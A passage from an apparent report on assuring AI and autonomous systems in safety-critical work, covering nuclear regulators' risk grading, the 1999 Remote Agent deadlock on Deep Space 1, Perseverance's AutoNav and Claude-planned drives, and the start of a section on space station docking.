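In waste sorting, it matters a great deal whether anyone would notice the AI's mistake, but the four boxes leave this out. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a study for ONR, adds it to the grading. A failure is detectable if conventional monitors can easily pick it up or if it is obvious to a person at the time or soon after. An undetectable failure is plausible but wrong, or takes expert analysis to find, and will probably go unnoticed until it affects something else.

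Adelard's grades appear below, with three systems added as illustrations. Adelard designed the scheme for a plant's control systems, so it fits the weld inspection and waste sorting systems only loosely.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable failure** | Low | Low: the pond robot's camera misses an obstacle, and the whiskers touch it | Medium |
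| **Undetectable failure** | Low | Medium: the sorting AI overlooks an item, and nobody checks it | High: the weld AI clears a film with a serious defect |

The pond robot gets a low grade because its whiskers cut the power on contact and the assumed radiation dose from a collision is small. Weld inspection gets a higher grade because a serious defect might stay hidden until the weld leaks. The sorting system falls between the two if a misplaced item would cause only minor harm. A site that handles more dangerous items might have to move the sorting system one column to the right.

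An operator often cannot change how much harm a failure would do, but it may be able to make the failure detectable. Passing every item through the gamma detector would lower the sorting system's risk grade from medium to low, even if the AI did not improve. Having a person check the results may not make failures detectable, because some AI errors look just like correct answers. Adelard therefore warns operators not to assume that a supervisor will step in.

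Adelard grades autonomy separately, as low for systems that inform or advise, medium for those with limited control, and high for fully autonomous ones. These grades are relative, since an advisory system that misleads a reactor's operators could still be very dangerous. The scheme also leaves out how often an AI fails, because Adelard considers that hard to estimate, especially for inputs unlike the training data. An operator therefore can't use the grades alone to show that a risk is within ONR's yearly limits.

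### An order for introducing AI

Adelard recommends starting with simple, less critical systems and developing assurance methods for limited control before trying full autonomy. The easiest systems to justify would be those with no effect on safety functions, such as software that predicts when a part will wear out, ranks alarms for an operator or helps engineers draft safety documents. An error in an AI-written design could still cause harm later if nobody checked it.

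More demanding systems would affect safety, but guards would limit what they could do. An AI might adjust a valve only within fixed bounds, or shut down equipment, with a conventional system as a backup. In other systems the guards could not catch every error, but the possible harm would be small or the system could fall back to a safe state. For these, Adelard suggests letting a simpler program, such as a set of rules, veto the decisions of a more capable neural network. This resembles the "governor" that RAIN proposed for robots.

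The hardest systems to justify would be those whose failure could significantly damage a safety function. Adelard doesn't rule them out but expects tight restrictions, such as a ban on full autonomy without effective human supervision. These restrictions could remove the benefit of using AI. In some safety-critical applications, using AI may not be feasible at all.

Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is still near the start of this work. Adelard's plan allows one to five years for dealing with the first AI systems, which would have undemanding safety roles, and three to ten years for more complex ones. It expects operators to be able to justify general-purpose AI tools, or AI in critical roles such as those in control rooms, only in the longer period. Adelard acknowledges that the timing depends on how much the industry wants AI and how quickly research progresses.

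ONR gave its own summary of the 2026 research in the sandbox report. Where an AI failure would have significant consequences, research has so far been "unable to identify suitable ways to assure safety and security". ONR also sees serious difficulties where workers interact with AI. But it accepts that operators can use AI successfully in a wide range of applications when they combine it with other technology. It has begun to see signs that a suitable design for the whole system may be enough to demonstrate safety in some of these applications.

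These statements are compatible because most of the progress has been in limiting the consequences of AI failures rather than in showing that AI will not fail. The research has not yet produced an accepted argument for using AI in a task where it must be right and nothing else can catch its mistakes.

### The American and international position

The NRC has reached a similar view of its existing rules. A review it published in October 2024 found its regulations and more than 500 guides generally sufficient for AI, though clarification might help in some areas. In November 2026 the NRC still described the review as a foundation for future work. Its website now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because of a presidential order of 29 September. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence*, the new term refers to the same technologies as the old one.

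The US has moved faster on rules for running reactors with fewer people. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), an industry association, reports that the NRC's Part 53, a broad set of rules for new reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026. The rules include options for smaller crews and remote operation, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*. An operator would still need a licence for its own reactor.

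A second set of rules, Part 57, would go further for microreactors. Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules* describes these as reactors designed to generate 20 megawatts of electricity or less, and notes that no commercial one is running yet. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let applicants include equipment and procedures for running a reactor from another site or autonomously. One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, according to Power Magazine.

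The NRC published Part 57 as a proposal on 1 May 2026. A presidential order required a final version by 23 November, according to NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), but none seemed to be available in early December. The same order requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that critics thought the administration was reducing the regulator's independence.

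The case for autonomous microreactors rests largely on the limited harm they could do. Applicants would have to meet entry criteria meant to select simple designs with low potential radiation doses, and the NRC could then focus its analysis on the worst possible accident. If that accident is tolerable whatever the controller does, the NRC has less reason to ask how the controller makes decisions. Autonomous operation also does not require AI, since conventional software with fixed rules can run a simple machine for long periods.

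International bodies have mostly produced general guidance and trial discussions. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran an international sandbox on using AI to monitor power stations in real time and has published the results, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) describes the industry's use of AI as mainly pilot projects and limited deployment. In April 2026, the IAEA was still preparing another document on the safety and security of AI in nuclear facilities, according to ONR's sandbox report. It did not appear to be out by early December.

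## Formal checking of Remote Agent, and its deadlock in flight

In May 1999 NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control a spacecraft for a total of about a day and a half. The spacecraft, Deep Space 1, was testing new technology on its way to an asteroid. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had used a model checker on part of the program. Remote Agent still deadlocked in flight, because of the same kind of error that the model checker had found elsewhere in the code. The spacecraft was not harmed, because its safety did not depend on Remote Agent working correctly.

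### Goals instead of commands

Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a list of commands, each with a set time. Remote Agent could work from goals instead, such as photographing certain asteroids over the next week and running the engine 90% of the time. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes its three main parts.

The planner turned goals into a schedule. If the goal was to photograph an asteroid, for example, the planner would first schedule a turn to point the camera at it. The executive broke each task into commands, sent them one at a time and checked that they had worked. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware to work out what had failed, and suggested repairs. If no repair worked, the executive requested a new schedule from the planner.

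Engineers wrote Remote Agent's models of the spacecraft by hand, and general-purpose reasoning programs used those models to choose actions. It did not use machine learning. NASA first planned to make Remote Agent part of the probe's main flight software, but in March 1997 the mission adopted software from an earlier Mars probe instead, and Remote Agent became an experiment lasting at most six days.

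### Tests on five kinds of simulator

Nobody could list every sequence of commands that Remote Agent might send, because the same goals could lead to different commands depending on when a fault occurred or how long a turn took. Remote Agent might have to make a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day flight. Tests on accurate simulators also ran no faster than real time, and the team managed only 10 tests in four weeks on one of those simulators.

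The team therefore started with the flight it expected and varied the goals, the faults and their timing. It ran most of these tests on fast, crude simulators. Remote Agent used the same interface to the rest of the spacecraft on every simulator, so the team expected many of the results to hold on the more accurate ones.

| Simulator | Accuracy | Speed | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstation | Lowest | 35 times real time | 269, of the planner only, for each of six releases |
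| Babybed | Very low | 7 times real time | More than 300, for each of six releases |
| Papabed | Medium | Real time | 10, once |
| Hotbench | High | Real time | 10, for each of two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | High | Real time | 2, on the final release |

Some failures needed an unusual combination of conditions. In one, the planner ran out of time only for certain combinations of engine start-up time, time until the next photographs and turn length. The automatically generated tests covered pairs of conditions, so they could not reliably find a failure that depended on three.

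Late in the project, the team worked out 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. The tests revealed two more bugs. The planner would still fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times, or about 14 minutes of the two days. The team accepted this and prepared a procedure to handle it.

Fixing a bug also became harder to justify as the flight approached, because any software change could invalidate earlier test results. From January 1999 a board reviewed every proposed change. It rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. The board often preferred to fly with a known bug and avoid the conditions that triggered it.

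### Five errors in part of the executive

The executive ran many tasks at once, and they could conflict. One task might try to turn the camera on while another tried to turn it off. Each task therefore had to lock the condition it needed, such as "camera on", before bringing it about. A background program checked that the locked conditions still held.

In April and May 1997, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center analysed this part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker. Havelund, Lowry and Penix (2001) describe the work in *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, gives a fuller account of what happened before and after the flight. Reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model by hand took the researchers 12 person-weeks, and checking the model took about another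 week. Each run explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states and finished within 20 seconds.

They checked two properties. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that depends on it must eventually stop. The researchers found five errors:

- One could leave a lock in place after its task had ended.
- Three could let tasks continue after a condition they relied on had failed.
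- One made the program run some code twice, which wasted time but was otherwise harmless.

The first four errors appeared only when tasks interrupted each other at particular moments. Remote Agent's programmers said they probably would not have found these errors without formal checking.

The search found bugs, but it did not prove the executive correct. The researchers had simplified the code informally, so the model might have left out some of the code's errors. They were also evaluating the method and had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive. Remote Agent's qualification for flight relied on conventional tests.

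### What protected the spacecraft

NASA approved the Remote Agent flight internally. Because Remote Agent was an experiment, it did not have to meet the testing standards for ordinary flight software. The mission placed several limits on what the experiment could do to the spacecraft.

Ground controllers or the probe's conventional fault protection could switch Remote Agent off completely with one command. The fault protection kept running underneath Remote Agent but reacted to faults slightly later, which gave Remote Agent the first chance to deal with them. If Remote Agent was too slow, the fault protection would shut it down and handle the fault itself.

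Remote Agent also controlled only some of the spacecraft's equipment. It could point the spacecraft only in directions that kept the solar panels facing the Sun, and it could run the ion engine for only about 12 hours, to keep the probe on course for the asteroid. The team worried about temperature changes if Remote Agent switched the camera off, so they simulated a stuck camera switch for the whole flight. This kept the camera on and also tested the diagnosis program.

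With these protections in place, Bernard and colleagues saw only two ways Remote Agent could endanger the probe. It could use too much memory, computing time or radio capacity, or it could send a harmful command. The team tested the first with a script designed to use up those resources. For the second, engineers reviewed the commands from the expected flight, and a program checked them against the mission's rules.

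The mission team had intended to begin with a 12-hour trial of a plan made on the ground. On 6 May, a fault unrelated to Remote Agent put the probe into a safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The team skipped the trial and went straight to the two-day test. Bernard and colleagues take this as strong evidence of the team's confidence in Remote Agent, but the shortage of time also helps explain the decision.

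### The deadlock

Controllers handed the spacecraft over to Remote Agent on Monday 17 May with a single command, according to Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*. The first surprise was that the planner searched much longer for a plan than it had in a ground test the day before. The spacecraft had a different file of asteroid targets, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It found a correct plan, but the team admitted feeling the same discomfort with unpredictable software that critics of autonomy had expressed.

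At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, controllers noticed that Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop as expected. Two threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side) in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for the other.

1. The first thread checked whether a new signal had arrived from the second. None had, so it prepared to pause until one did.
2. Before it paused, the second thread sent the signal.
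3. The first thread had already finished checking, so it missed the signal and paused anyway.
4. The second thread then waited for a reply, which the first thread would send only after waking up.

The remedy is to put the check and the pause in a critical section, which this part of the code lacked, so that they run as a single step no other thread can interrupt.

The model checker had found the same pattern in 1997, in the background program that monitored locked conditions. That program could check for changes, find none, and then pause just after one occurred. The researchers had suggested a critical section there too. But programmers wrote the faulty flight code after the 1997 analysis ended, and nobody model-checked it before the flight.

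Testing missed the deadlock because it could occur only if the second thread sent its signal in the brief gap between the check and the pause. The tests did not control the order in which the threads ran, and that order could change with the computer's other work. Havelund and colleagues report that the error never appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests on the flight testbed. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a news release from JPL, which ran the mission, gives the total number of ground runs as about 3,000.

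If those runs had been independent and representative, they would have shown with 95% confidence that the deadlock affected fewer than 1 run in 1,000. The deadlock then occurred on the first flight. That could have been bad luck, but Havelund and colleagues say nobody had anticipated the conditions in which it happened. Many of the runs also used crude simulators, and the software changed between releases, so the 3,000 successes were much weaker evidence than the same number of independent, representative runs would have been.

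### A second flight with the same bug

The spacecraft remained healthy throughout the deadlock. The team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information, then stopped the experiment. Remote Agent had been in control for 29 hours and had met about 70% of the test objectives. The team found the error by late Tuesday afternoon and soon wrote a correction.

Mission managers refused to send the correction to the spacecraft because the team had not tested it enough. Instead, the team designed a new six-hour flight and tested it overnight. The managers judged the risk of another deadlock acceptable, partly because the error had never appeared on the ground simulators. This was weak evidence, since the simulators had not revealed the error before the first flight either. But the new flight was short, and the team had a procedure for meeting most of the remaining objectives even if the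 deadlock returned.

Remote Agent ran again on Friday 21 May. This time a lost message left it with incorrect information about the engine's state. The team had known it was vulnerable to lost messages but had considered a fix beyond the scope of the experiment. The error was harmless, and Remote Agent completed its objectives.

The mission could accept a known bug because another deadlock would mainly have threatened the experiment. If the probe had needed Remote Agent to stay on course or keep its batteries charged, both the untested fix and the uncorrected program would have been risky.

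### Finding the error over a weekend

After the deadlock, the Ames researchers tried to find out whether their methods could have caught it. They received the executive's code on Friday 21 May without being told where the error was. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modelled the suspicious part in Java and checked it with Java PathFinder, a tool they had developed after the 1997 project. By Sunday morning they had reproduced the deadlock.

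The test was only partly blind, because the researchers knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997. They therefore did much of the searching themselves and used the model checker to confirm their suspicion. The experiment shows that model checking could expose the error once someone had chosen the right few hundred lines, but not that it would have found the error in the whole executive.

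Other evidence favours formal methods for this kind of error. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, cite a comparison on rover flight software in which model checking, static analysis and runtime monitoring were each better than conventional testing at locating timing errors between tasks.

Bernard and colleagues concluded that a costly formal analysis of Remote Agent's underlying reasoning programs could benefit several missions, because those programs stay largely the same while the models of the spacecraft change with each mission. Their tests had concentrated on the models and had checked the reasoning programs only as a side effect.

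*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) argues that testing and simulation alone don't provide enough evidence to certify an autonomous robot. The deadlock supports this view if certification means showing that the software is correct. But Deep Space 1's managers approved Remote Agent without such a demonstration, because they had limited its authority and could switch it off.

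### Grasping a dead rocket motor

More recently, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues applied proof, monitoring and hardware tests to a robot meant to remove debris from orbit. The robot would use a camera to choose where to grip the nozzle of a spent rocket motor, then grasp it and pull the motor closer. They tested the system in simulation and on the ground, and no agency had to decide whether it could fly.

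They began the verification when the software was almost finished, whereas the other robotics projects in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) used formal methods from the start. They first wrote 20 requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that turns restricted English into formal logic. Then they used Dafny, the proof tool also used for Safe-ROS, on the part of the software that cleans up the camera's three-dimensional image and the part that chooses the grip.

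The team proved that the cleaned image is never empty and never has more points than the original. They also proved that the chosen grip is one of those the program calculated, that the selection step picks the one with the best angle score, and that the program reports when it finds no grip. The proofs apply to a Dafny translation of the robot's Python code, with simplified versions of the library functions it uses.

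Some of these results guarantee less than they seem to. If one filter would remove every point from the image, the Dafny version returns the unfiltered image. This meets the requirement that the result not be empty, but the image may be useless for finding the nozzle. If no grip meets the ideal score, the program returns the first grip on its list. An engineer would still have to show that the robot can hold the motor with that grip.

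The team generated runtime monitors for eight requirements. They then reduced the gripper's force to 40 newtons, below the required 180. The motor slipped out, and the monitors correctly reported violations of the limits on grip force and pulling distance. But in these experiments the monitors read log files after each run, so they could not have prevented the slip. A monitor that acts during operation can also reduce the proof needed. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018) point out in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* that if a monitor restricts a robot to safe behaviour, only the monitor needs verification.

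The hardware tests exposed mistakes in the requirements. The simulated robot gripped with 180 newtons and pulled the motor at least 0.3 metres. The real gripper could not always reach its 180-newton maximum, and a safety mode on the arm shortened the pull. Based on experiments, the team changed the requirements to a grip of 100 to 180 newtons and a pull of 0.2 to 0.5 metres. A mission would need its own evidence that 100 newtons is enough to hold its target.

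The experiments also assumed that the motor was motionless relative to the spacecraft, which engineers would need a way to confirm before using the robot in orbit. The proofs therefore support a small part of a future safety argument, but the tests showed more about whether the robot could catch something.

### NASA's current software rules

NASA now has guidance on AI that did not exist when Remote Agent flew, but it still treats AI as a kind of software. Its engineering handbook states that AI "is implemented in software and governed by software development processes", so a project that uses AI starts from the same rules as any other software project.

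The main engineering rules took effect on 8 March 2022 and expire on 8 March 2027, according to NASA (2022). Software for crewed missions must meet the rules' Class A requirements and parts of a separate standard for human spaceflight. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) is also mandatory. It covers software from conception to retirement, including independent verification and validation, in which a separate team examines the software.

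NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in the handbook, explains that AI needs further attention because it may behave probabilistically, depend heavily on its data, get worse as conditions change, or change when a supplier alters a component. The handbook sets expectations for evaluating AI, managing uncertainty and maintaining human oversight throughout the system's life. Most of these problems hardly arose with Remote Agent, whose models were written by hand and did not learn.

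Under an earlier version of the handbook, software is safety-critical if a hazard analysis shows, for example, that it could contribute to a hazard, control a function involved in one, or reduce the resulting damage. Both an AI controller and the guard that stops it could therefore qualify. Under these criteria, having a guard doesn't automatically exempt the controller from the rules for safety-critical software, though it may reduce the danger.

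A machine-learning handbook from ECSS (2024), the European body for space standards, covers the robustness of systems controlled by a neural network. It also describes a "safety cage" outside the learned component, meant to keep such a system away from catastrophic states. Deep Space 1's fault protection had a similar purpose, although it monitored the spacecraft's condition and did not depend on why Remote Agent had chosen a command.

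## Mars rovers that choose their own path

Remote Agent controlled a spacecraft for about a day and a half, but NASA's Mars rovers have chosen parts of their own route for decades. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) notes that every one of them has had some ability to drive itself. The newest, Perseverance, landed in February 2021 and has driven itself more than 30 kilometres.

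NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) builds the rovers, drives them and decides how much they may do on their own. No outside regulator has to approve that decision and no crew is at risk, but JPL can still lose the mission. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in soft sand and never got out.

A radio signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover from Earth in real time. Its drivers send a plan for the day, or for a weekend, and see the results later.

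### From a pair of images to a path

Perseverance steers with a program called AutoNav, whose current version is also known as ENav. It works in a loop:

1. Cameras on the mast take a pair of images of the ground ahead, about once per metre of driving.
2. The computer compares the two images to work out distances and builds a map of the ground's height.
3. AutoNav lays many possible paths over the map and ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness.
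4. Starting at the top of the list, it checks whether the rover could pass safely over the ground along each path.
5. The rover takes the best path that has passed by the time the checking stops. If it can find no safe path, it stops.

AutoNav considers about 1,700 paths, typically within 6 metres of the rover, and runs the full check on only a few, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026). Earlier rovers paused for about two minutes at each step. Perseverance usually processes the next images while it drives, so its wheel motors now limit its speed to 4.2 centimetres a second.

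The safety check is difficult because the rover's six wheels hang from jointed arms, so its tilt depends on where every wheel comes to rest. An exact answer takes repeated calculation, which is too slow for the rover's computer. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu and Ghosh, 2018) describes JPL's shortcut, ACE. It estimates the highest and lowest points at which each wheel could rest, then calculates the worst possible tilt and clearance.

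In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the rover's belly is 60 centimetres above its wheels, and the wheels could settle anywhere from 5 to 15 centimetres above a reference level. A rock under the belly rises 50 centimetres above that level, so the clearance could be anywhere from 15 to 25 centimetres. If the rule requires 20, ACE rejects the path, even though the actual clearance might be enough. The method will reject some safe paths, but it shouldn't accept an unsafe one as long as the map is accurate.

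The check covers only the shape of the ground. A smooth patch of deep sand looks as good to AutoNav as smooth rock.

### What people decide, and what stops the rover

The drivers make up for some of this. They usually draw the first stretch of the route themselves, up to 30 metres, using images from the rover's last position. Then they hand over to AutoNav, with waypoints (fixed points along the route) at most about 120 metres apart. They also mark keep-out zones around hazards and valuable objects that AutoNav can't recognise, such as possible sand traps and dropped sample tubes.

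Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe several other limits in *Roving on the Edge*. The main ones appear below, along with the limits from the 2022 drives.

| Limit | How people set it | What the rover does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-out zones | Drivers draw them for each plan | Drives around them, or stops if they block the way |
| Tilt | 16 degrees at landing, later raised | Rejects steeper paths |
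| Wheel slip | Engineers choose a limit to suit the ground | Ends the drive if the wheels slip too much |
| Position tracking | Engineers choose how many failures to allow | Ends the drive if it cannot measure its own progress |
| Driving time | Drivers allow for radio contact, temperature and the Sun's height | Stops when time runs out |

The slip and tracking limits can end a drive even when AutoNav has found a path it rates as safe. Both depend on visual odometry, in which the rover compares successive images to measure how far it has moved. If the wheels have turned enough to travel one metre but the images show only 40 centimetres of movement, the rover is slipping by 60%.

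In March 2022 the keep-out zones stopped a drive that was meant to pass between two craters. The rover's estimate of its own position gets less certain as it drives, so AutoNav stays further away from each zone. In a made-up example, suppose the gap is 20 metres wide, the rover needs 3 metres, and the possible error grows by 2 metres for every 100 metres driven. After 425 metres the possible error is 8.5 metres on either side, which leaves only the 3 metres the rover needs. The real rover stopped about 470 metres into its weekend plan. The drivers had expected this, and they used new images to correct its position estimate and sent it through.

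Since February 2026, Perseverance has been able to make this correction itself by matching its images to a map taken from orbit. The calculation runs on a fast commercial processor that lacks protection against radiation and has at least 46 unreliable memory cells. JPL therefore makes the rover repeat the calculation until two answers agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. Repetition will catch a random memory error but not a mistake in the map or the matching program.

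People can also loosen a limit. Visual odometry had succeeded 99.83% of the time by December 2025, but the failures came in clusters. At that average rate, a 50-metre drive with one measurement per metre would have about an 8% chance of any failure. On one such stretch of almost featureless ground in November 2024, the rover had 21 failures. For the next drive, the team turned off the usual stop and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. Maimone and colleagues justify this by the firmness of the ground and by the rover's mechanical design, which should let it free itself even after 20 metres of driving without progress. The team had reasons for this exception and made it for one place, but it also wanted the drive to go ahead.

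### How JPL approves a change to the driving software

The 16-degree tilt limit came from the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. It was so cautious that steep or rocky ground prevented any use of AutoNav for two months in spring 2024. JPL formed a team to adapt the software. The team used Monte Carlo studies, which simulate many drives under randomly varied conditions, to support changes to limits such as tilt. It also changed some of the code.

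New code has to pass tests on a working copy of the rover on Earth before a review, where each approver accepts or rejects the release. In this case, engineers had removed several wheel motors from the test rover for a separate endurance test. JPL delayed the review by six weeks, to 17 June 2025, but the driving tests were still unfinished by then.

The project then approved a compromise. Engineers would complete the tests for any driving change they couldn't switch off, and the other new features would stay disabled on Mars until their tests were done. Perseverance began using the software in August 2025. Deep Space 1's managers had faced a similar choice with Remote Agent and kept the old software, which still had a bug. JPL could compromise because it had built the new features so that they could be disabled.

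JPL has become more cautious about some software changes, even though nobody is at risk. It has sent Perseverance a small software fix about once every 30 months, compared with once every nine months for the older rover Curiosity. Maimone and colleagues attribute this largely to a requirement that Perseverance still be working when a future lander comes to collect its rock samples.

### What the driving record can support

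JPL came to rely on AutoNav in stages. NASA reports that on one drive in September 2021, Perseverance covered 8 metres to build its first map and then 167 metres with AutoNav. In spring 2022 JPL used AutoNav for a month-long dash to an ancient river delta. The rover covered 5,063 metres in 24 drives, and AutoNav planned 94.8% of the distance.

The choice of route contributed a lot to that result. The direct route was 2.4 kilometres long but crossed sand ripples and rocky outcrops, so JPL chose a 4.8-kilometre detour over terrain similar to what AutoNav had already handled. The planners expected the detour to be faster, because the rover could cover 200 to 250 metres a day on it but less than 50 on many days of the direct route. No drive in the campaign ended with the rover stuck. Analysts review the rover's condition before each new plan, and they gave only one "No-Go", after a software bug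 restarted the computer in the middle of a drive.

By December 2025, Perseverance had driven 75% of its 42.3 kilometres in the mode where it detects obstacles and steers around them. Maimone and colleagues also give a figure of over 90%, which seems to include stretches where AutoNav assessed the ground while the rover followed a path sent from Earth. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) similarly counts the distance that AutoNav "evaluated", which was 88% at that time. Both measures are far above the share for earlier rovers, which used AutoNav for less than 7% of their driving.

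The rover had driven 31.9 kilometres in the full avoidance mode without a crippling accident. If the risk were the same and independent for every kilometre, we could be 95% confident that such accidents happen less than once in about 10.6 kilometres. JPL hopes to drive up to 100 kilometres in all, so this record is far too short to justify the plan by itself. People had also chosen the ground partly because AutoNav could cope with it.

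JPL's confidence therefore has to rest mainly on the cautious clearance check, the limits and the fact that a stopped rover can usually wait for help. Perseverance has still been able to do useful work under these precautions. On 11 October 2026 its total distance reached 45.22 kilometres, the furthest any vehicle has driven on another world, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026).

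Choosing what to study needs much less protection. Software called AEGIS finds promising rocks in the rover's images and aims an instrument at them without waiting for scientists on Earth. If it picks a dull rock, the mission loses some time, power and data. As long as fixed limits keep the instrument from pointing at the Sun or the rover, a bad choice does no damage, and scientists can choose a better target the next day.

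### Two drives planned by Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints chosen by Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

Claude ran on Earth and never controlled the rover directly. JPL's engineers gave it orbital images, data on slopes and material from their years of driving. It identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a route from ten-metre segments. It then criticised and revised its own work, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Claude also wrote the commands in the rover's specialised programming language.

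JPL ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. JPL describes this as a check that the commands were compatible with the rover's software. Anthropic adds that the simulation predicted the rover's positions and checked for hazards, and that JPL uses it every day. The 500,000 figure counts quantities tracked in the simulation, not separate tests of the route.

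Engineers also checked the plans, and Anthropic reports that they made only minor changes. The one change it describes was in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. This is hard to reconcile with JPL's statements that the AI used the same imagery as human planners and that the route needed no input from them.

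The correction also concerned sand, which AutoNav is poorly equipped to judge. AutoNav could be expected to find a rock too small to show up in orbital images, where one pixel covers 30 to 60 centimetres. If Claude had led the rover into soft sand, the main onboard protection left would have been the slip limit, which acts only after the wheels have begun to lose their grip.

Neither JPL nor Anthropic names the person or board that approved the drives. JPL runs the rover for NASA, so the approval was internal and may have required little that was new. Human drivers also make mistakes, and JPL already had ways to simulate and review their plans and to stop the rover if something went wrong. Claude's plans could go through the same process.

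### Checking each plan instead of certifying the planner

To trust Claude as a planner, JPL would need evidence about the routes it will produce in future, and two successful drives provide almost none. By the formula for failure-free trials, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 22%. Even that figure would be for Claude and the engineers who corrected its work, rather than for Claude alone.

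Checking a plan is a smaller task, because the engineers only have to decide whether this route over this ground is good enough to send. They don't need to know why Claude chose it or how well Claude would plan a route in a different crater. Similarly, AutoNav's program for ranking paths can be crude because ACE checks a path before the rover takes it.

Researchers have used this property to bring machine learning into AutoNav. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) uses learned rules to re-sort the list of paths so that ACE checks safe ones sooner. In tests, this greatly reduced the number of ACE checks, and the rover succeeded at least as often as before. If the learned rules sort the list badly, the rover wastes time or takes a longer path, but ACE still has to approve that path.

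The approach depends on conditions that a Mars drive meets unusually well. The whole route is planned before the rover moves, and it is short enough for a person to inspect. Mars is unlikely to change much between the check and the drive, and the rover can stop if the ground differs from the map.

Even so, a check can find only the kinds of error it has information about. In autumn 2024, before any AI planned a drive, JPL's route planners judged a slope of 15 to 20 degrees easy because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The ground was so loose that many drives ended early. A simulation that assumed firm ground would have approved the same route whether a person or Claude had drawn it. The ground-level images helped in December 2025 because they gave the reviewers information the planner didn't have.

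A better planner can also make the checks less effective. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5% of one planner's routes have a serious flaw and reviewers catch 95% of those. They miss 25 flawed routes in every 10,000. If only 1% of a second planner's routes have a serious flaw, but the flawed routes look so plausible that reviewers catch just 70% of them, reviewers miss 30 in every 10,000.

According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude would halve route-planning time. JPL can keep its checks as they are if the time is saved in drawing the route. But if it later saves time by reviewing routes less, it will be relying on Claude's planning and will need much more evidence that the planning is reliable than two drives can provide.

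### Uses of AI in 2026

As of early December 2026, JPL does not seem to have announced another drive planned by a language model. According to collectSPACE, the rover's newest software makes it steer less and check its position mid-drive.

Research has moved towards the problem of sand. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) proposes a learned estimate of how easily a rover could cross a piece of ground, based on factors such as wheel slip. The estimate would supplement AutoNav's map of the ground's shape. It would need more evidence behind it if the rover could use it to treat a doubtful slope as safe than if the rover could use it only to rule out paths, because wrongly ruling out a path would mostly cause delays, while wrongly treating a slope as safe might leave the rover stuck.

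A language model could also help people understand a plan that other software has made. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for planning missions like that of VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. A conventional planner chooses the route between drilling sites. Scientists can ask the assistant to explain the route or to run the planner again with a different start time or drilling site, but the assistant cannot override the planner.

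In tests, 90.9% of the model's answers were faithful to the planner's results, far more than when it worked without access to the planner and its data. A wrong answer cannot steer the rover, but it could lead the scientists to choose a worse plan, for example by understating the risk of running late. They would be safer reading that risk directly from the planner's figures.

Delays matter more on the Moon because VIPER runs on solar power and has to stay in sunlight as much as possible. Perseverance can stop and wait for its drivers when it finds no safe path. If VIPER stopped in the wrong place, a shadow could reach it before its drivers decided what to do.

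## Automatic docking and free-flying robots at the International Space Station

People have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000. Uncrewed cargo ships dock with it automatically, and robots have worked beside the crew in its cabin. A bad decision by a Mars rover can end a mission, but a spacecraft that hits the station could kill everyone on board. The station's partners, led by NASA and the Russian agency Roscosmos, therefore want protection that still works after one failure, and sometimes after two.

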